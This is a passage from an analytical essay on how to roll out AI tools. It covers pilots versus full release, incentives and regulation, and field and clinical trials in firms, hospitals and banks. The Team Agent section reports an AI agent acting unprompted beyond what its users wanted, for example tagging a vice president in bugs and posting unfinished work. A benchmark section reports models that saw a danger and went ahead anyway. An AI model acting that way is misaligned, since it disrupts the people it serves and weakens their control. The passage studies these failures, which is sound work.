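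If the possible harm were below 100 instead of 150, full release would be worth more than even a perfect pilot, because the hospitals would expect to gain from the first period of full use. This is similar to Acemoglu and Lensman's rule about starting where damage is small. A tool that writes up staff meetings doesn't need as much caution as one for drug orders. Safeguards can also make full release the better choice. If a pharmacist's check cut the possible harm to 50, full release would be worth 14 and a perfect pilot 9.25.

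### Which harms a small pilot can show

A pilot can reveal wrong doses, but only if staff notice them. Suppose the hospitals write 100,000 drug orders per period, and a harmful tool gets one in 1,000 wrong. A 5% pilot covers 5,000 orders, so it has a 99% chance of producing at least one wrong dose. If staff notice only one wrong dose in ten, the chance that they notice any during the pilot is 39%, well short of the 66% needed. If better checking lets them notice one in four, the chance rises to 71%.

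Even this overstates what the pilot can show, because doctors also write wrong doses. A single error doesn't show that the tool is worse than they are, so the hospitals would have to compare error rates, which takes more cases. The hospitals would also learn little about patients with rare conditions. If one order in 1,000 is for someone with an unusual kidney condition, the pilot will include only about five such orders.

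In a bank, a small pilot could similarly reveal that a tool misreads applicants' incomes or invents figures in letters to clients, since staff can check both against documents. Bad lending decisions take longer to show, but they take just as long at full scale, which is usually a reason to run a pilot. Suppose the harm in the example took two periods to appear at any scale, and the plan covered three periods. Full release would be worth −5 − 5 + 9 = −1, while a pilot that always revealed the harm would be worth −0.25 − 0.25 + 9 = 8.5.

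Other harms appear only when many firms use AI at once. If one bank sells bonds on an AI model's advice, it will normally find buyers at close to the market price. If forty banks use the same model and all sell on its advice on the same morning, the price may collapse. A pilot at one bank almost certainly won't reveal this. Similarly, an applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, but that doesn't help if every bank relies on the same model and makes the same mistake. Gans calls these equilibrium effects, and doubts that lab testing can find them.

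An AI tool that finds a few more items to bill for would make one hospital richer, so the hospital's pilot would look like a success. But if every hospital used it, insurers would probably raise premiums or buy AI tools of their own to reject claims.

These harms are the best case for Gans's argument, but they also count against giving every firm the same model at the same time. Broad and equal access makes banks more likely to act alike, especially if one model is clearly the best. A pilot could reveal some of the danger if it included every lender in one town, instead of 5% of applications across the country. That wouldn't work for bonds, which banks trade in a national or global market. Regulators could simulate a market in which many banks follow the same model, but the results would depend on guesses about how people and firms would react.

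### Noticing harm and undoing a release

The figure of 4 for full release assumes that the hospitals are certain to notice a harmful tool after one period. If they notice with probability r, full release is worth 14r − 10, which is negative when r is below about 71%. On these numbers, full release is better than the pilot only if it raises the chance of discovery by at least 34 percentage points. That is plausible for harm from banks acting alike, but much less so for the missing drug allergy in a clinic note, because if nobody compares the notes with the records during the pilot, nobody is likely to do so after the release.

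Hospitals may also be unable to stop using the tool. If the chance of this is 50%, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the value of full release falls from 4 to −3. The value of a perfect pilot falls only from 8.75 to 8.4, because the hospitals would be using the tool for only 5% of their orders.

This is a version of a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, too much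 else depended on cars.

A lab can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but a hospital that has relied on the model for two years may be unable to work without it. It may have laid off its transcribers, rebuilt its record system around the tool and hired young doctors who have never written a discharge summary unaided. Competition also makes it harder to stop using a tool. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that once everyone sees a technology as the future, rivals compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. A bank that suspects a problem with its AI lending tool may keep using it because its competitors do.

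Collingridge recommended decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo them at little expense. A hospital could do this by keeping its old process running in some wards, or by making sure it can switch to another lab's model. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. The objection is fair to raise against Collingridge, who thought such predictions impossible for a new technology, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the example, being able to withdraw the tool is worth 7 if the hospitals release it everywhere and only 0.35 if they run the pilot, so they should spend much more on this ability before a full release.

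### Who gains, who is harmed and who decides

So far the example has assumed that hospitals give equal weight to benefits and harms. Suppose instead that they receive all of the benefit but bear only a fifth of the harm, with patients and their families bearing the rest. For the hospitals, full release is worth 10 − 3 + 9 = 16 and a perfect pilot 0.5 − 0.15 + 9 = 9.35. They will choose full release, although society would do better with the pilot. They would have to bear more than two thirds of the harm to prefer the pilot. If they bore less than a fifteenth of it, they would have no financial reason to withdraw the tool even after learning that it was harmful.

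A lab that charges for usage has a similar incentive, since full deployment brings in twenty times as much revenue as a 5% pilot. The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation encourages caution, but only about harms that people can trace to the tool.

Firms have selfish reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait while the technology improves. Full deployment has a cost that the firm can't recover, and the system it builds may benefit only partly from later improvements. Rapid progress can therefore make it sensible to experiment now and commit later. But Tewari, a venture investor, leaves harm to other people out of the model. A firm that follows this advice will end its pilot when it has learned enough about its own costs and profits, which may be long before anyone has learned enough about harm to patients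 or borrowers.

Making firms pay for the harm they cause would bring their incentives closer to society's. In a later working paper, Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability should work reasonably well when a patient can prove they received a wrong dose, but it would do little about an error that nobody notices or a market crash in which forty banks each played a small part.

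In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that taxes on harm also fall short, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs. They propose that the regulator first decide whether an AI system can be released immediately or needs a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. The hospitals faced essentially the same choice, but here the regulator makes it.

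A regulator can also raise the limit on use gradually from 5% instead of jumping to full use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that people learn about both by using it more and by letting time pass. The firm in their model cares too little about harm, or gains too much from success, and may know more than the regulator. They show that a cap on use that rises at a rate depending on what has come to light so far gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows. Firms may go more slowly than the cap allows, and the regulator doesn't need to tax or reward them for their speed.

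How well the cap works depends on the regulator's information, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap and how to enforce it. A lab would also have to choose how to divide access. To keep use at 5%, it could let every hospital use the tool on 5% of its orders, or let 5% of hospitals use it on all of theirs. The first option is more equal and tests the tool on a wider range of patients. The second makes it easier to pay for careful checking and to see what happens when a whole hospital comes to depend on the tool.

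## Field experiments: what firms and teams do when given AI

Theory can explain why a loan officer is better placed than a lab to find a good use of AI, but it can't establish whether the loan officer will look for one. Researchers have tested this by giving AI to some workers or firms at random and comparing them with others. In the largest of these experiments, people were left to use the tool on their own, and they mostly used it to do their existing work faster. In the experiment most relevant to labs' policy, every firm had the same models, and those that also saw how other companies used AI found many more uses.

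### Access on its own

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. But they spent as long in meetings as before and wrote about as many documents, so they don't seem to have taken on new kinds of work. Unlike changing how one handles email, shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement.

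Take-up depended heavily on the employer. At one firm the average worker used Copilot in 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Training or management may explain this, but the researchers had no data on either. Firms also differed in what they did with the time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, found that meeting time rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at just as many, so an average of no change may hide firms that reorganised in opposite directions.

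This experiment was a weak test of whether access leads to discovery. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, so few teams could have redesigned their work around it. The researchers also measured how much time workers spent in applications such as Word, but not what they did there, so the data could not show whether anyone had found a new use for Copilot.

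Encouragement from employers may matter more. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish data in which 8% of chatbot users had entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% in workplaces where the employer promoted it. But employers weren't randomly assigned to promote AI, and those that did may have been changing their employees' jobs anyway.

### Showing firms where to look

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning dealt with this problem by keeping access to AI the same across firms and randomising what firms learned about using it. They studied 515 start-ups in the AI Founder Sprint, a three-month online programme at the business school INSEAD. The median team had four people, according to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. A little over half of the start-ups already had customers.

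According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, all the start-ups in the experiment received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from companies including OpenAI and Google Cloud, a three-hour technical class each week and a chance to pitch to investors. The two groups differed only in the content of a one-hour weekly workshop. The 260 control firms learned standard start-up methods, such as how to describe their ideal customer, while the 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

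One of those companies was FazeShift, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices. This job normally takes eight steps, with clerks copying information between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions. Using AI only to draft the final email faster would have left all that copying in place. Another company, Ryz Labs, gave the same product description to several AI coding tools at once, then tested the results on users before choosing a version.

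The treated firms did better on most measures:

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1 per firm, or 44% more | Founders' weekly reports |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Founders' weekly reports |
| Paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely to gain them | Founders' weekly reports |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Founders' weekly reports |
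| Outside capital wanted | 39.5% less | Founders' expectations |
| Labour wanted | No change | Founders' hiring plans |

Both groups used AI about equally for research and writing. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, which founders working alone with the tools were less likely to consider.

The revenue result is the most striking, but also one of the less certain. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and an average can nearly double without much change for a typical firm. Suppose nine firms in ten earn $1,000 in both groups, while the tenth earns $20,000 in the control group and $46,000 in the treated group. Average revenue is then 1.9 times as high in the treated group, although 90% of its firms gained nothing. The real gains were probably more widespread than that. But *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by thinkingaides written with help from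 AI models, points to a chart in which 48.1% of control firms and 46.6% of treated firms had any revenue. If the chart describes the end of the programme, the treated group earned more because some firms sold more, rather than because more firms made sales. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers.

The researchers registered their plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), before the results came in. It lists the number of uses as a primary outcome and revenue, capital and labour as secondary outcomes. Another primary outcome was whether each firm would still be operating six months after the programme, but the paper came out in March 2026, too early to measure this.

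The capital figure measures what founders expected to need, not what they spent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a fall of just over $220,000 per firm, with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if the workshops had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. But the workshops taught more than how to use AI. One of the case studies was Ranger, a software-testing company that sold a manual service at first, automated it later and put off raising money. A founder could learn from Ranger to ask investors for less without finding any new use of AI.

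This also affects the researchers' estimate that each additional use raised revenue by about 26%. That estimate is the table's 1.9-fold difference expressed per use, since 26% compounded over 2.7 extra uses gives roughly 1.9. It is correct only if the workshops raised revenue entirely by increasing the number of uses.

The number of uses has a different weakness. The treated founders spent an hour a week hearing that they should apply AI across their firms, so they may have been more likely to remember and report each use. Independent reviewers removed invalid and duplicate entries, but they couldn't add uses that founders in the control group had forgotten to mention.

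As thinkingaides points out, the researchers also counted tasks but not errors, so they didn't measure how good the uses were. One start-up had an AI agent act as a "clinical affairs specialist" and write plans for clinical trials, with no mention of an expert checking them. That counts as a use even if the agent misread the regulator's guidance. Some of the 2.7 extra uses per firm probably only appeared to work, and ten weeks is too short to tell which.

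### What the start-ups imply for labs

Even with these doubts, the experiment is good evidence that firms with the same access to AI can differ in how many uses they find. Every firm had the same models and technical training, but the group that also received a few hours of examples found many more uses. Founders with technical backgrounds didn't benefit more than others, so the control firms probably had trouble knowing where to look for uses.

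But the experiment didn't measure the value of access, because every group had it. The control firms found about six uses each, which they couldn't have done without a model. If a lab withheld its model from most firms and sent them case studies instead, those firms would still need the model to apply what they learned.

FazeShift and Ryz Labs worked out the methods in these examples themselves, and a business school then passed them on to 255 other firms. This suggests that labs should rely on firms to find uses but not leave each firm to find them alone. A lab could cheaply pass on examples to every customer, provided that firms are willing to share what they find.

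A count of uses per firm can also exaggerate how much a lab would learn. If 100 start-ups copy FazeShift's invoice process, they report 100 uses, but the lab learns about only one. Copying is good for the start-ups and possibly for the economy, but if every firm studies the same four examples, they may all look for uses in the same areas.

Banks and hospitals are very different from these start-ups. Buteau observes that a start-up founder with three colleagues can replace the firm's invoice process over a weekend, whereas a bank would have to involve its finance department, auditors and probably several software suppliers. The founders in the experiment had also chosen to join a programme about AI. Examples might help a bank even more, because it has more departments where uses could be overlooked, or they might achieve nothing, because nobody there has the authority to act on them. The firms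 in the Copilot study were closer to banks in size, but they had no comparable programme of examples, so the two experiments don't establish whether examples would help a bank.

### Telling people how to work

If examples help, a lab or software company might go further and prescribe how people work with AI. Microsoft researchers tried this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*). They put the employees in pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. Everyone had Copilot. Half of the pairs worked however they liked, while the other half had to meet by video, talk through the plan and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

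The pairs given the prescribed process wrote worse plans, and far fewer of them produced one at all. Of the 165 people the researchers could classify, only 37 followed the process, while 77 couldn't meet their partner online and 51 met but used Copilot separately. The process, which had looked sensible to Copilot's developer, failed partly because people couldn't get into a call together.

The experiment has serious flaws, which Farach and colleagues acknowledge. All the free-working pairs took part in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so tiredness might explain some of the difference. An AI model graded the documents, and their length affected its scores. In a second task, the best documents from employees who had learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" were better than the best from those who had learned how to operate it. This fits the start-up results, but the same flaws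 apply.

AI can also change how many people a job needs. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, so a company could give one person work that used to take two. But the researchers decided who worked alone, so the staff didn't discover the new process that the experiment tested. Farach and colleagues note that pairs with AI did best of all, which is a reason to keep the second person when quality matters more than cost.

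AI may disrupt a process that already works for experienced staff. In a randomised experiment on customer service at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found signs that AI assistance interfered with the routines of the best-performing agents. Mollick expects such people to be the best at judging where AI helps. They might still be good at judging this, but they have less reason to keep trying the tool if it slows them down.

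### The jagged frontier

Finding a use for AI only helps if people can tell whether it works, and skilled professionals can get this wrong. The best-known evidence is still a 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Mollick and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

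About half of the consultants did 18 tasks, including analysis and persuasive writing, to develop an idea for a new shoe. Those with AI finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. Their work also got much higher marks from graders who didn't know who had used AI.

The others had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. Senior consultants had designed this case so that the spreadsheet seemed to support one answer, while details in the interviews pointed to another. As Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts, GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed it to the wrong answer:

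| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Score for coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The researchers called this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged frontier". Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work, so their apparent difficulty didn't show which one AI could do. The most worrying result is that the groups that were wrong more often also wrote more convincing answers, as measured by coherence scores. A manager who judged this use of AI by reading the reports and timing the work would have called it a success.

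The introduction to prompts didn't help and may have hurt, although the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Training people to operate a model is different from teaching them when to distrust it. The experiment also included only one task on which using AI made people do worse, and the researchers chose it because they expected GPT-4 to fail. The result therefore shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

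Tasks outside the frontier are probably less common now. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the researchers expected tasks to move inside the frontier as new models came out. Clark describes a later MIT study in which workers judged AI on about 3,000 tasks from their own kinds of jobs. In mid-2024, leading models succeeded half the time on tasks three or four hours long. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on week-long tasks. Models improved on many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of work.

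This makes it less likely that AI will remain unable to do whole areas of office work, but a higher success rate doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. People will check every report if an assistant makes a mistake in half of them, but if it makes one in every fifty, they may stop checking and miss the remaining mistakes.

### Five months with an AI teammate

Most of these experiments lasted from half an hour to a few months and measured outcomes researchers had chosen in advance. Researchers at Google ran a longer, more open-ended study. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, an AI agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It had its own account, read the teams' chats and documents, and could act without being asked, for example by reporting a software bug or scheduling a meeting.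 Colleagues who hadn't built the agent interviewed 17 of its users, choosing people with both good and bad opinions of it.

Some of Team Agent's work was very useful. When a technical lead asked about a design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier, which had got lost in the chat, and the lead approved it. Team Agent also found a bug using an approach that one user thought no human would have tried. Another user called it a "lifesaver".

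Most of the failures were social. Team Agent treated old drafts as current and left comments about contradictions between them. The comments took many developers away from their work the next morning. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When one user told colleagues that a poster was going well, Team Agent posted a link to the unfinished version. It also offered to arrange meetings to settle disagreements that the participants were enjoying.

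One user described a problem the developers would have struggled to predict. When someone asked for help in a group chat and the agent replied, human colleagues assumed the request was being handled and said nothing, even if the agent's reply was useless. In a usage log, this would look like a quick response. The developers could discover the problem only by asking the person still waiting for help. The engineers von Hippel and Tyre studied had to visit the factory floor for much the same reason.

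Using the system also revealed problems with its safeguards. To protect privacy, the developers had sensibly stopped the agent from using private conversations when it spoke in a group, but some users wanted to brief it privately, as they would a project manager, and have it act on what they said. Teams also had to approve a list of people whom the agent could message directly, yet one user couldn't remember anyone agreeing to such messages. Other users moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, into chats without the agent. A developer relying on the agent's records would therefore have learned least about the discussions people wanted to keep it out of.

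Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent's freedom to act unprompted led to both its greatest successes and its worst failures. They recommend starting an agent with narrow powers and widening them as the team comes to trust it. One team had already done this, treating the agent like a new hire and giving it low-stakes tasks in an internal chat.

The study can't establish whether Team Agent saved time overall, because it had no comparison group and relied on users' memories. Four of the 17 users had used the agent for only a week. The developers and interviewers also worked for the same company and seem to have learned all this from its own staff, so the study supports learning through customers less than it appears to. A lab can learn a lot about office work from its own staff, but it has no hospital ward or loan department to learn from.

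Once someone has found a social failure, labs can test for it before the next release. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) presents a benchmark that covers failures such as overlooking a task nobody owns or missing why a teammate has gone quiet. When models failed at information sharing, emotional intelligence or initiative, they had identified the problem beforehand in only 12% to 20% of cases.

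### When the model changes during the trial

AI products keep changing while they are being tested. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 teams of students who worked with an AI agent for five weeks, and even in that time the agent's configuration changed and a technical error wiped out one session. Google's developers deliberately revised Team Agent as they learned from it, so someone who joined in the fifth month used a different version from someone who joined in the first.

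A bank running a 12-month trial of AI in lending would face a harder choice about model updates. It could keep the same version throughout, if the lab still offered it, and get a clear result about an old model. Or it could accept each update and get a result that describes a mixture of models, none of which it had tested for long. The bank could also run the same few hundred old loan files through every new version to see whether the answers change. That test would be inexpensive and worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether loan officers had begun to check the AI's answers less carefully.

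New models may also fail for different reasons. In the teammate benchmark, weaker models more often missed the problem, while 62% of the frontier models' failures came after the model had identified the problem. If a hospital had trained its nurses to point out dangers that an old model overlooked, it would need a different safeguard for a new model that identified a danger and went ahead anyway.

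## Controlled trials in healthcare and finance

The start-ups at INSEAD found more uses of AI when they saw examples, but the researchers didn't measure how well each use worked. Controlled trials measure this for one use at a time. The case for relying on firms is stronger if hospitals and banks themselves propose uses that turn out well in trials.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI helps with tasks such as spotting a tumour in an image comes from randomised trials in breast screening and colonoscopy, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The best-known of these trials, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read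 every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists look for cancers. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which radiologists using AI software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and had 44.2% less reading to do. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm, so the main outcome was the number of "interval cancers", which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a 12% difference.

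That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the software if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. So they showed that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better. ecancer nevertheless reported in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

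Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the software for the saved labour alone.

The developer proposed this use. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara is a specialised product for reading mammograms, so the trial provides little evidence on whether hospitals can find good uses for a general-purpose model. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial.

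Even a hospital that buys a specialised product has to decide where to use it in the screening process, and the best choice depends on how many radiologists the hospital has. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other prospective trials of different arrangements. In one, AI and one radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the other, in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, adding AI raised cancer detection by 13.8%. The review averages the results of all three trials but advises against using the average because the trials addressed different questions.

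### Diagnosis in a simulation

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, without patients. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from The New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A separate AI model holds the full case file and gives out only the information requested. If the doctor or AI orders a test that isn't in the file, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that they were pursuing the wrong diagnosis.

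MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 treated antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. MAI-DxO's questions to the patient included one about hand sanitiser, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

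Most of the skill came from the underlying model, o3, which solved 78.6% of the cases on its own, compared with 79.9% for one version of MAI-DxO. Organising the work differently mainly saved money, cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to about $2,400.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. Doctors without references solved 22% of the difficult cases, so access to references closed nearly a quarter of their gap with MAI-DxO. In the 2025 version, Microsoft had barred doctors from using references, partly because they could have found the answers online.

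The doctors were also generalists working alone. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist, and Microsoft didn't compare MAI-DxO with a team of specialists. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. The simulation also leaves out the pain and risk of tests, the wait for results, and patients who forget to mention a symptom. A different comparison of AI with doctors had a similar limit. Someone interviewed about it in NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) conceded that the AI would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

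Microsoft's results are still a good reason to test the system on real patients, and simulation is a cheap and safe way for a developer to find out whether such a trial is worthwhile. Microsoft plans a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

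### A tool that clinics designed

The best test of an AI use proposed by a healthcare provider comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see most patients. In early 2024, Penda added an AI Consult button to its record system. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how an officer who wanted advice had to click the button and choose among several prompts. Officers did so in only about 60% of visits.

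Penda then redesigned the tool to check every visit in the background and show a green, yellow or red light. Officers can ignore a yellow light, but they have to read a red warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much Penda had to learn by trial and error. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the treatment, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions gave red warnings whenever an officer left out part of a patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but recording every detail would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. Dismissing one red warning could also set off another.

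A lab would have struggled to work any of this out without the clinics, so the study by Korom and colleagues is good evidence for the first two premises, that labs lack sector knowledge and that firms can discover uses. The study also shows another reason to care about fast models. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o over slower reasoning models that do better on hard medical questions, because advice is of little use if it arrives after the officer has decided.

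But Penda was an unusual customer. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study, and Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had already built a simpler reminder system. Its success with the design supports close partnerships with capable providers at least as much as giving every clinic access to AI.

In the first study, about half of Penda's clinicians had the tool, and independent physicians read the notes from a sample of the 39,849 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

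### Whether the patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients over 12 weeks. It randomised officers instead of patients because officers would use what they had learned from the tool even when treating patients without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that hadn't cleared up.

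Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Yet after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Suppose AI cuts failures from 1% to 0.8% at a low-risk clinic and from 4% to 3% at a high-risk one. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients with AI attend the high-risk clinic, and 3,000 of the 4,000 without it attend the low-risk one, the overall failure rate will be 2.45% with AI and 1.75% without, making AI look harmful even though it helped at both clinics.

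NPR's story on the trial, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and said that it was not statistically significant. Listeners would be unlikely to guess that more patients in the AI group had failed to recover. The adjusted 23% figure is probably the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model, and 16 clinics provide limited information for that model.

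Evidence for AI Consult gets weaker as the measure gets closer to patients' health:

| Who or what judged the tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who used it | All those surveyed said it improved care, and 75% said "substantially" or similar |
| An AI model reading the notes | 22% fewer treatment errors |
| Physicians reading the notes | 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Patients, in follow-up calls | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without AI; possibly due to chance |
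| Treatment failure in the randomised trial | 23% lower odds after adjustment; possibly due to chance |

The tool may still help patients despite these results. Most people who visit a clinic with a cold recover whatever the officer does, so better care will prevent few failures, and a trial needs a huge number of patients to detect the difference. But a firm that looked only at the first row would have been much too confident that the tool helps patients.

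The notes may also have improved more than the care did. A tool that reminds an officer to record a child's temperature makes the note look better even if the officer had already taken the temperature. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan, saw an AI model's feedback and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and judged both plans without knowing which one had benefited from AI. The researchers also ordered laboratory tests for common conditions. They had introduced the tool themselves.

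Note quality is a more suitable outcome for AI that drafts notes for doctors. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which clinician-reviewed AI drafts were better than notes clinicians wrote alone, and no less accurate or efficient to produce. A small pilot can measure the quality of a typical note, but someone would have to compare about 3,000 notes with what patients said to have a 95% chance of catching a missing drug allergy if that error occurs once in 1,000 notes.

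### Should Penda use the tool anyway?

AI Consult cost about four cents per patient to run, not counting staff time and the cost of building it. The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which works out to about $8 per failure prevented. If the tool prevented only one failure per 1,000 patients, the cost would be about $40 per failure prevented. At that price, a clinic manager doesn't need strong proof of benefit to buy the tool, provided it is safe.

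The safety results are encouraging but incomplete. The trial's reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to AI Consult. However, zero such cases among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. A panel judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

The tool may also have distracted officers from other things. Officers with AI were less likely to identify patients at risk of type 2 diabetes. This could be a chance result, because the researchers compared many outcomes. But staff wouldn't notice a side effect like this themselves, since they can't see which warnings they would have given without the tool.

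### What a bank would have to measure

None of these trials took place in a bank, and their methods suit some banking work much better than the rest. Customer service is the easiest to test. A bank can randomly assign calls to staff with or without AI and learn within days how many customers had to call back. It could also check whether AI slows down its best staff, as the experiment at Alibaba suggested it might.

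Trials in lending take longer, but banks have an advantage over clinics because they already record whether borrowers pay. Suppose 4% of borrowers default, and a bank hopes AI will help its loan officers reduce this to 3%. It would need about 5,300 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large lender could make that many loans quickly but would then have to wait a year for the results.

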